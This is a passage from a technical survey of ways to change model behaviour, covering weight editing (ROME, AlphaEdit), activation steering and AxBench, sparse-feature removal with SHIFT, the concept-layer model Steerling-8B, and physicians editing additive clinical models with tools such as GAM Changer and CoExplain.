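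In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran realistic tests on many editors, including AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME. They compared the editors with SCR, which stores new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. The table gives percentages for a DeepSeek model trained to reason at length.

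| Method | New fact, one edit | New fact, many edits | Related facts, one edit | Related facts, many edits | Unrelated facts, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 41.9 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

Every method scores low in the last column, but the unedited model scores only 15.5 there. AlphaEdit loses about half of that and SCR loses none. Ren and colleagues also found that a reasoning model could produce the right next word after an edit and then return to the old fact in its written reasoning.

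A single edit mostly leaves other cases unchanged, but the damage from many edits builds up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that answers about similar subjects got steadily worse. In tests by Ren and colleagues, accuracy on mathematical reasoning was almost zero after 100 edits with ROME.

Their explanation starts from how unevenly a model uses its activations. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others; in one layer of Llama 3.1, the largest and smallest scales differ by a factor of 40 million. The relative size of an edit along direction k is

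Rₖ = |cₖ| / sₖ

where cₖ is the change that the edit causes along that direction and sₖ is the usual size of the activations there. A change of 0.01 is trivial where activations are usually around 10, but it is ten times the normal signal where they are usually around 0.001. For ROME, larger relative changes did go with worse results on all four of the paper's measures. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was statistically significant, and it kept nearly all of its mathematical reasoning after 100 edits. The paper's conclusion that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities is therefore too strong for its own results, although AlphaEdit did still damage unrelated facts. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

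A person can predict very little of an edit's effect beforehand. The formula guarantees that the edited matrix turns k\* into v\*, which anyone can check with arithmetic. But the guarantee covers only one layer and one average key, so the editor can't use it to predict what the model will write about Pierre Curie's vaccines.

Later edits tend to erase earlier ones with both ROME and MEMIT, though ROME loses almost three times as many facts. Another person might also find an edit and undo it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a rank-one change leaves a trace in the weights from which an analyst can work out the layer and the kind of fact edited, which is reassuring if the concern is tampering.

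### How the newest editors do

ROME and MEMIT are now four years old, and models can withstand many more edits made with newer methods, at least in their developers' own tests. *ManiEdit* (2026) made 500 successive edits with passages of free text to two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. The models stayed close to their original accuracy at judging the sentiment of a sentence, whether it is grammatical, and whether two sentences mean the same, while accuracy collapsed with the older editors. These three checks of general ability are much easier than the mathematics in the tests by Ren and colleagues, so they may miss subtler damage.

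*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) covers editing several facts about the same subject. On a Qwen model, its method led the alternatives through 40 successive edits, with an overall score of 64.9%. On a Llama model, it scored 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40, which the paper treats as the point where accumulated changes become too large. These methods can't be ranked by their figures, because the facts, the number of edits and the scoring all differ.

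Ordinary fine-tuning has also recovered some of its reputation. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes its poor record to how earlier researchers ran it. When the model is trained on all the edits together in small batches, as in normal training, fine-tuning is competitive with the specialised editors and needs no theory of where facts are stored.

All these methods change facts, but most of what a domain expert wants to change is closer to a rule, such as "treat asthma as raising the risk". Meng and colleagues did not test ROME on logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Someone could use ROME to make a model complete "Asthma makes pneumonia" with "more dangerous", but there is no evidence in these experiments that the model would then rank asthmatic patients differently.

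### Steering by a direction or a feature

The simplest version of steering adds a direction w to the activations h at one layer:

h → h + αw

where α sets the strength. One way to get w is to average the activations over texts that contain a concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. Another is to take one of the features that a sparse autoencoder separates out and hold it at a chosen level. If feature f is at strength z and someone fixes it at α, the activations become

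h → h + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. Fixing a feature is thus also a way of adding a direction, except that the amount depends on how active the feature already is. Setting α to 0 removes the feature. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors cancel out, because software adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with rival methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Each method had to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer scored 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The researchers also used AUC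 to measure how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
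| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Direction from a probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The last row shows that a probe is among the best ways to detect a concept but among the worst ways to produce it. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised detection to 0.917 but left steering at 0.157. Hase and colleagues had found the same gap between locating a fact and editing it. Increasing the steering strength did not solve the problem for any method, because stronger steering always made the model worse at following the request.

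Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, so that a feature often active on posts tagged "baseball" gets that name, and kept only the best matches. On several forums, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, although LoRA had been tested on a harder list of concepts. The simpler concepts also raised the scores for prompting, which still outperformed the features. The results suggest that bad labels caused part of the original failure, which matters to anyone who has to pick features by name. But Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a controlled way of damaging the model, and don't recommend it for products.

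Steering has been more useful in experiments, such as Goel and colleagues' test of a refusal feature. Some newer models, covered in the next section, have named concepts built in during training so that people can steer with them.

### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

The closest example to the asthma edit in an ordinary network is in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier, on top of a small language model with 70 million weights, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender, and nothing in the data could show that this was wrong. As with asthma, only a person who knew what the model was for could see the problem.

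Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's error would change if each sparse-autoencoder feature were set to 0, and keep the features with large effects. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most, and at the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it has anything to do with the task.
3. Set the features judged irrelevant to 0 for every input.
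4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

The researchers judged the 67 features themselves and rejected 55, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentage of its answers that matched the person's profession, the percentage that matched the person's gender, and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups.

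| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The edit worked in most of the cases it was meant to cover, and the people making it had correctly predicted its direction from the features alone. Their judgement was also good. When the researchers instead used the gender labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for detecting gender, accuracy on professions was the same 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

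The third row is relevant to the fifth test because the classifier did not return to relying on gender, even though gender still predicted every label in the retraining data. SHIFT keeps the rejected features at 0, which leaves the classifier little information about gender to learn from. This avoids the kind of relearning that would undo the asthma edit. The underlying language model did not change during retraining. If it had, it might have learned another way to pass information about gender to the classifier.

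Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. They also acknowledge that anything the autoencoder misses stays unreadable, and in their model it missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in activations. The features in their task were also easy to judge, since most people can recognise a feature for female-associated words. A feature that encodes a hospital's admission habits would be harder to spot.

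Follow-up work has focused on reducing the human labor and computing time the method requires. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with software and used the automated version to grade autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) kept a manual search for gender features, and reports that its method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. Neither paper tests whether people outside machine learning can make the judgements.

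### Telling the model, or training it again

A person who wants a language model to behave differently can usually just ask for the change in the prompt. Prompting won on AxBench and on the benchmark of related facts, and SCR, which also works through the prompt, beat every weight editor that Ren and colleagues tested. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters for what the experiments reveal about the model's internals, but not for someone who only wants to change its behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team similarly advises its own researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, and to design new ones only when those have failed.

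The methods differ in what they ask of the person using them.

| Method | What the person supplies | Who can use it | What they can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | A new fact | An engineer with access to the weights | The answer to that prompt, usually, but not its consequences |
| Steering | A direction or feature, and a strength | An engineer with access to the activations | The topic, but not how much quality will suffer |
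| Feature removal | A verdict on each feature | An engineer, with an expert as judge | Which habit will weaken, but not by how much |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the right behaviour | An engineer, with an expert writing examples | Behaviour on similar examples, but little else |
| Instruction | A sentence | Anyone who can write to the model | Roughly what the sentence asks for, with no guarantee |

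An instruction changes nothing in the model, so it is not quite an edit by the definitions used here. A company can still get much the same effect by placing one before every conversation. A determined user may find a way around the instruction, however, and a long one slows the model down, whereas weight edits add no such delay. Wu and colleagues also point out that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reveals how the change works inside the model, so testing is the only way to find out how far it reaches.

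Instructions also don't work on many of the models that experts might want to correct. The 1997 pneumonia network, for example, does not take text as input. To correct a network like that, a doctor would have to ask an engineer to retrain it or to search its internal components for something to remove.

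## Language models trained with a built-in concept layer

If a network's designers built in labelled components from the start, an engineer would not have to search for the right one to remove. Guide Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, built Steerling-8B on this idea. It is a language model with about 8 billion weights and a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts just before its output. The layer resembles the concept layers that Koh and colleagues built for X-rays and birds, but is much larger. The company released the weights in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the full account in August. Guide Labs also sells a platform that runs on the model, which Plant and Guo (2026) present in *Introducing Clarity*. Most of the results below come from the company's own staff.

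### Where the concepts came from

Madsen and colleagues found no list of concepts broad enough to label the training text of a general language model, so they built their own in four steps.

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly a paragraph each.
2. A language model tagged every chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and so on, producing about 14 million different tags.
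3. Software grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters, and discarded about 17,000 that did not hang together.
4. The language model named the remaining clusters, and software merged near-duplicates.

Short lists of tones, demographic references and safety topics brought the total to 33,732 labels. A smaller network then learned to assign these labels and applied them to the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

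These labels are rough. The language model that wrote the tags also graded samples of the network's labels from 1 (absent from the text) to 5 (central to it), and the average grade was 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success, although the grading instructions define it as only weakly or tangentially related.

They also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in its chunks, measured by

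lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

A word that makes up 2% of the text in those chunks and 0.1% of all text has a lift of 20. Nine annotators saw only the lists and tried to name each concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline and dismissed 17% as noise. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. On a scale of 1 to 5, the software's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names taken from other, similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

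The second part of the study covered one concept in a thousand, and Madsen and colleagues say that it validates their method of naming concepts, not every name. A bigger limitation for someone editing the model is that the annotators compared names with words from the training text and never looked at what the finished model does with a concept. To check that, the researchers listed the words that each concept in the model makes most likely and had a language model rate how well they fit the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, but the same language model had also named the concepts.

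### Splitting a score exactly

Steerling fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. For each blank, a transformer (the standard network behind language models) turns the surrounding text into a list of 4,096 numbers, h. For each possible token y, a standard language model would multiply each number in h by the matching weight in a list W_y and add up the products to get the token's score, ℓ_y. A higher score makes the token more probable.

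In Steerling, two small networks first read h. One estimates the strength kᵢ of each named concept, and the other the strength uⱼ of 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meanings training was free to choose. Each concept has its own direction, Kᵢ or Uⱼ, and the model rewrites h as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where ε is whatever the concepts leave over. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

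ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, which equals the concept's strength times K_c·W_y (or U_c·W_y for an unnamed concept), and ρ(y) = ε·W_y is the part that no concept accounts for. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

Suppose the model is completing "When renting a flat, check the" and is choosing between "lease" and "location". The numbers here are made up.

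| Part of the score | "lease" | "location" |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law, strength 0.8 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 |
| City life, strength 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Leftover | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.6 | 1.8 |

If "lease" and "location" were the only candidates, "lease" would have a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)), or 86%. The simplest way to suppress a concept is to set its strength to 0, as *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes for an earlier version. Without tenancy law, "lease" scores 1.2 and "location" 2.2, so the probability of "lease" drops to 27%, which anyone could calculate from the table before making the change.

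The score for "location" went up because the tenancy law concept had been lowering it. In the real model, subtracting a concept for academic publishing raised the scores of unrelated words such as "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only positive contributions. In the example, "location" would then stay at 1.8 and "lease" would have a probability of 35%.

The split of h is exact for any concept directions, even random ones, because ε is defined as whatever is left over. For the same reason, suppressing a concept works only if the software holds ε fixed. Recalculating ε afterwards would restore the missing 2.4. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a split can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and they rely on training to prevent this. They reward named concepts for matching the labels, train the unnamed ones to reconstruct what the named ones miss, and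 penalise overlap between the two. They also randomly remove the leftover during training so that the model cannot depend on it. Early in training, they often replace the estimated concepts with the labelled ones to discourage leakage.

### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a score the concepts carry with

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |leftover|)

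where each term is a total contribution with its sign ignored. For "lease" in the example this is 3.3/3.6, or 92%. Steerling averages 88%, rising to 89% after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests.

That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which appear to account for most of it. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran the February release on a desktop machine with the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that named concepts contributed only 7–18%. The strongest named concept for "popular" was, appropriately, about popularity and fame, but for "Python" it was about type names in code. One sentence is a very small sample, and the share may have changed since, but the measurement came from someone outside the company.

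Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that one unnamed concept responds to British spelling, another to "you" in six languages and another to broken characters. Researchers found these meanings by inspecting the concepts after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If Morishige's figures are typical, the sizes of the contributions are exact, but the names for most of them are post-hoc explanations.

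Evidence is mixed on whether the model needs the leftover. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a leftover, performance dropped enough that they decided to keep it.

### Five conditions, and the part that stays opaque

Madsen and colleagues propose five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable.

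1. *Nativeness.* The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement.* The explanation predicts how much a change to one of them will alter the score, to within a stated tolerance.
3. *Validity.* Training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.
4. *Interpretation.* The description of each variable is accurate.
5. *Coverage.* The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

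The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A model can pass the first three and fail the fourth. With leakage, for example, a user can still calculate exactly how suppressing a concept will change a score, but the concept's name misleads them. The user chooses the tolerance and the required share, so whether a model meets the definition depends on those choices.

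The conditions apply to particular explanations, and Madsen and colleagues say that meeting them doesn't make the whole model understandable. The concept layer holds about 4% of Steerling's weights. The other 96% belong to an ordinary transformer, which computes the strength of each concept in a way nobody can read. If Steerling answers a sum with "7", a concept such as "arithmetic" may explain why the answer is a number, but probably not why that number is 7.

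In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) objects to concept layers in general, arguing that a single layer shows only one cross-section of a computation with many steps. A person therefore cannot use it to trace a bad output to the step that went wrong. Yang prefers several readable checkpoints. For example, a system that handles refunds could expose the amount it has decided on before it pays. Yang concedes that nobody has a set of symbols broad enough to do this for everything a language model covers.

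A forum post with the same title as the February announcement, *Steerling-8B*, raises a different concern, that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The concepts do affect them in the literal sense, since every active concept adds a known amount to the scores. But the transformer could compute an answer first and then activate whichever concepts produce it, and the breakdown of scores by concept would look the same.

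### Steering tests

Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept as others steer an ordinary model, by adding a direction to the activations in many layers of the transformer, not only in the concept layer. Here the direction, K_c, is already part of the model's weights, so nobody has to estimate it after training. But its effect passes through the opaque part of the model, so the exact split cannot be used to predict the output.

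They tested 72 concepts. A language model gave each text two grades from 0 to 2, one for containing the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average grades.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

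Steering brought in the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. The first three rows describe the model after its main training, when roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. That training had not included injected concepts, so steering broke the third condition. The researchers then trained the model in short phases, injecting concepts and rewarding it for activating them and using the associated words. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the overall score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left benchmark results almost unchanged. The model therefore needed separate training, in addition to the concept layer, to become reliably steerable.

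Averages can also hide texts that lack the concept. When the researchers calculated an overall score for each text before averaging, so that a text without the concept scored 0, the score in the last row fell from 1.148 to 0.963. These figures aren't comparable with the AxBench figures in the previous section, because AxBench also graded whether the answer followed the user's request.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran a larger test on the February release, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and reduced quality by 16%. Morishige tried the same release with a prompt about renting an apartment. Steering toward a tenancy-law concept at a strength of 2 changed the output from general advice about location and schools to text about unpaid rent and eviction. At a strength of 3 or more, the output broke down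 into repeated tokens.

Guide Labs has also used the layer to reduce harmful outputs. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), its researchers gave the model prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. They suppressed the concepts behind harmful answers, or copied in the pattern of concepts that goes with "I cannot help with that". Harmful outputs fell from 80% to 29%. The post reports that this worked better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a version of LLaMA, so the difference may partly reflect the models rather than the methods. All the prompts were meant to elicit harm, so the test didn't measure how often the same settings would make the model refuse a harmless request.

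### Whether steering is an edit

Steering takes effect on most concepts, but it may not cover every case a user has in mind, since 29% of answers in the safety test were still harmful. Many concepts on the list overlap, and the unnamed concepts or the leftover can carry some of the same content. The overlap penalty removes only linear correlations between named and unnamed concepts.

Suppressing a concept also changes other behaviour. Text quality falls, and a model with tenancy law suppressed is less useful to a tenant with a legal problem. A person can calculate exactly how suppression in the concept layer will change the next token's scores, but the calculation doesn't extend to a paragraph because each new token feeds back into the transformer.

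Steering works through the software that runs the model and leaves the weights unchanged. An operator can switch it on for every user, and it then changes behaviour on a whole class of inputs, as an edit does. Building the change into the weights would take more than deleting the concept's direction K_c. By the published formulas, that deletion would have no effect, because ε would grow to compensate. The software could apply the same setting again after more training, but the training may have changed what the concept represents. Outsiders would have trouble testing this because Guide Labs released code for running the model but not for training it.

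A bigger limit for an expert is that the concepts are mostly topics. A doctor could turn "asthma" up or down, but the pneumonia model's mistake was learning that asthma lowers the risk of death. That is a relation, and a list of topics has no entry for it. If Steerling had learned the same mistake, it would be somewhere in the transformer.

### Scaling and benchmark scores

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer makes models worse by training pairs of models with and without it. The models had from 10 million to 5 billion weights and included both Steerling's design and the usual left-to-right one. The researchers say the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of computation, but the amounts they list for models with the layer differ by a factor of about 30. Training Steerling took roughly 250 times the largest of those amounts.

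They found a small performance penalty that stayed the same across model sizes. They used the small models to predict a loss (average prediction error) of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. Larger models also matched the concept labels better, kept named and unnamed concepts more separate, and put less into the leftover that neither kind of concept captures. Part of this trend may come from the concept list, which has a fixed size and takes up 89% of the smallest model. Madsen and colleagues make the same point about the loss.

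The table compares Steerling with other small open models. Each column averages a different set of tests, in per cent.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 10% below the average of the other models, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After instruction tuning, the gap is 26%. Neither figure isolates how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in data, training and design. The paired small models are better evidence of that effect, but they are much smaller than Steerling. All of these models are far behind today's best.

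### Other ways to build in readable parts

In a survey of the alternatives, Gao and colleagues sort them into five families. One uses simple functions that people can plot, and another ties internal variables to concepts. A third keeps different kinds of information in separate parts of the representation, a fourth divides the model into specialised modules, and the last trains the model to use few connections at a time. They conclude that readable models no longer have to be much weaker than ordinary ones, but that every family has a drawback, whether less flexibility, a need for labelled data or more difficult training.

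Like Steerling, its predecessor CB-LLM, a concept-bottleneck language model, pairs named concepts with a second, unlabelled pathway. CB-LLM's designers used adversarial training to remove concept information from that pathway, so that the model could not bypass the named concepts. Its concepts were much narrower than Steerling's. For sorting news stories, they were categories such as sport and business. Gao and colleagues count models with side channels as interpretable by design, but say that these models give up some faithfulness for better performance. Steerling's leftover is also a side channel, and its unnamed concepts are in effect side channels too until somebody works out what they mean.

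Backpack language models split their scores exactly without any concept labels. Each word in the vocabulary has several *sense vectors*, and the model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. The network that sets the weights is still hard to read. But the sense vectors are the same in every text, so changing one alters what that sense contributes wherever the word appears. This is closer to a lasting edit than switching on a concept in Steerling.

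OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) address the part that Steerling leaves opaque. The researchers trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could cut a model down to a small circuit and follow it step by step. Nobody names the parts in advance, so people still have to work out what each one does, but they can see how the parts combine to give the answer. Making the weights sparser reduced performance, and the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Steerling has hundreds of times as many.

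## What happens when people do the editing

In most experiments so far, researchers edited models they had built, or a program simulated the expert. A few studies have asked doctors, data scientists or students to edit models and recorded what they changed. Several of the doctors worked with additive models like the one for pneumonia, which can be edited without programming by redrawing a curve on a screen.

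### Redrawing a curve

An additive model has one curve for each feature, and it scores a case by adding up the heights of the curves at that case's values. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how a common version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns its curves. Training cycles through the features. For each one, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds the tree to the feature's curve. The finished curve is a staircase with one height for each small range of values, so people edit the model by changing the heights of some steps.

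Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for this called GAM Changer. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, level it with a neighbouring step, replace it with a straight line, set it to zero, or force it to rise or fall throughout. To force a rise, the software looks for new heights s′ that minimise

Σ n_b (s′_b − s_b)², with s′₁ ≤ s′₂ ≤ …

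where s_b is the old height of step b and n_b is the number of patients on it. If four equally populated steps have heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the middle two both become 0.4 and the others stay put.

A physician on the team had trained a model on 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The physician edited it while discussing each change with three other researchers. The model predicted a slightly lower risk for children with a temperature of 103–104°F than for children just below that range. The physician suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, and flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. For breathing rates above normal, the physician forced the predicted risk to rise but rejected a straight line because it would have erased a plateau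 typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis.

Another edit reflected values more than medical knowledge. The physician knew that many of the lowest blood pressure readings were probably errors, but raised the predicted risk for them anyway because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm there.

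The team also edited the pneumonia model, with a machine-learning researcher making the changes and a physician advising. They removed the effect of asthma, giving asthmatic patients an average risk, and smoothed a sudden jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87. They also raised the risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to about that of people 30 years younger. This last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, because the model now predicted that two more survivors would die.

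Such a small drop is weak evidence that the edit was right, because an edit that affects 28 patients can hardly change the overall figure, right or wrong. The 5,000 patients also came from the training data, so they showed the same patterns that the physicians distrusted. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as a secondary measure for this reason. They planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but the paper has no results from patients.

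### Reviewing a whole model

Someone who approves a model for use has to review all of its curves, including those nobody suspects of being wrong. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes such a review at University Hospital Münster. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed its 80 curves and five maps over pairs of features in four hours, about three minutes for each curve or map.

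Of the 85 curves and pair maps, the reviewers found problems in 33 and removed 18. Five of those 18 were curves for a blood-clotting test. The hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019, so what the model had learned from older records no longer applied. Other curves contradicted medical knowledge. The reviewers removed all five pair maps because they could not work out what the maps meant for a patient.

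The table shows how the model did on held-out patients at each stage. The first score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds rare bad outcomes without raising many false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.06.

| Model | Precision-recall score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| Best 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Best 80 curves and five pair maps | 0.113 | 0.646 |
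| 67 curves left after the review | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The review improved the performance of the model that the reviewers saw, as Hegselmann and colleagues report. Removing the pair maps probably explains the gain, because the 80 curves had done at least as well before the developers added the maps. Removing the other 13 curves made no clear difference, given an uncertainty of about 0.02 in each score. On this evidence, doctors can remove parts they distrust with little loss of performance, though the scores do not show that their judgements were correct.

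The reviewers reported that most curves looked slightly wrong somewhere, and they found it hard to decide how wrong a curve had to be before they removed it. They caught themselves inventing explanations for odd shapes without evidence. The harder a curve was to understand, the more they tended to trust that the algorithm had found something real.

### Carrying an edit back into a network

The doctors could change these models directly because the models compute their answers from the curves. Editing a surrogate for an ordinary network doesn't change the network. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExplain, a system that transfers such edits to a network. It first fits a decision tree to a trained network's answers. A person rewrites the tree, software converts the new tree into a network, and further training improves that network within limits the person sets.

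The conversion resembles the one in the Door Corridor edit. Suppose a user writes that a patient has heart disease if they are at least 60, or if they are younger and have a cholesterol level of at least 240. Each test gets two neurons, one that outputs 1 for yes and one that outputs 1 for no. The next layer computes "and" as max(0, p + q − 1), and the output layer computes "or" as min(1, p + q). For a 50-year-old with a cholesterol level of 260, "under 60" and "at least 240" are both 1. The "and" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the network predicts heart disease, as the tree does.

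The network matches the tree exactly when it uses hard yes-or-no switches. Training needs smooth curves instead, so the network is less definite than the tree when a measurement is close to a cut-off.

Users can then ask for either of two improvements. One keeps the tree's shape and adjusts only its cut-offs, perhaps from 240 to 235. The other retrains the whole network, including some spare neurons, so the tree may gain, lose or rearrange branches. Training minimises

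L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_topology

The first term counts mistakes on the data, and the second counts the predictions on which the new tree and the user's tree disagree. The third is meant to keep the two trees similar in shape, as measured by the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. Users set λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, and can lock any cut-off they don't want the software to change.

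The limits on drift came from an earlier study, in which 14 university students wrote rules with a plain editor. The researchers showed them how accurate their rules were and gave them a reference rule that was more accurate. Most of the students still preferred rules that followed their own reasoning. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". The students were much less sure of numbers, such as what counts as a normal blood pressure, and wanted help with those.

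### What the students achieved

The main study had 43 participants, all from a university and aged 19 to 30. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could use CoExplain. The tasks were to predict income, house prices and heart disease. To make participants and the network disagree, Chen and colleagues split each dataset into two dissimilar parts, trained the network on one, and gave participants a "guideline" rule learned from the other to serve as their background knowledge.

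The first three rows of the table give the percentage of cases in which participants correctly predicted the network's answer, before and after seeing the tree.

| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network: income | 66.6, then 77.1 | 80.6, then 87.5 | 81.4, then 91.9 |
| Predicting the network: house prices | 61.6, then 61.9 | 82.5, then 89.6 | 80.6, then 87.6 |
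| Predicting the network: heart disease | 60.5, then 74.4 | 89.2, then 92.8 | 84.4, then 93.9 |
| Network's accuracy on its original data (%) | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Network's accuracy on the guideline data (%) | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| Changes needed to reach the guideline rule | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Editing operations | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | none | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Minutes spent editing | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

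Editors predicted the network far better than readers did, even with the tree hidden. But the editors were predicting networks built from their own rules, while the readers were predicting one that somebody else had trained. The result shows that people know a model they helped to write, though it is weaker evidence that editing teaches them how an unfamiliar model works.

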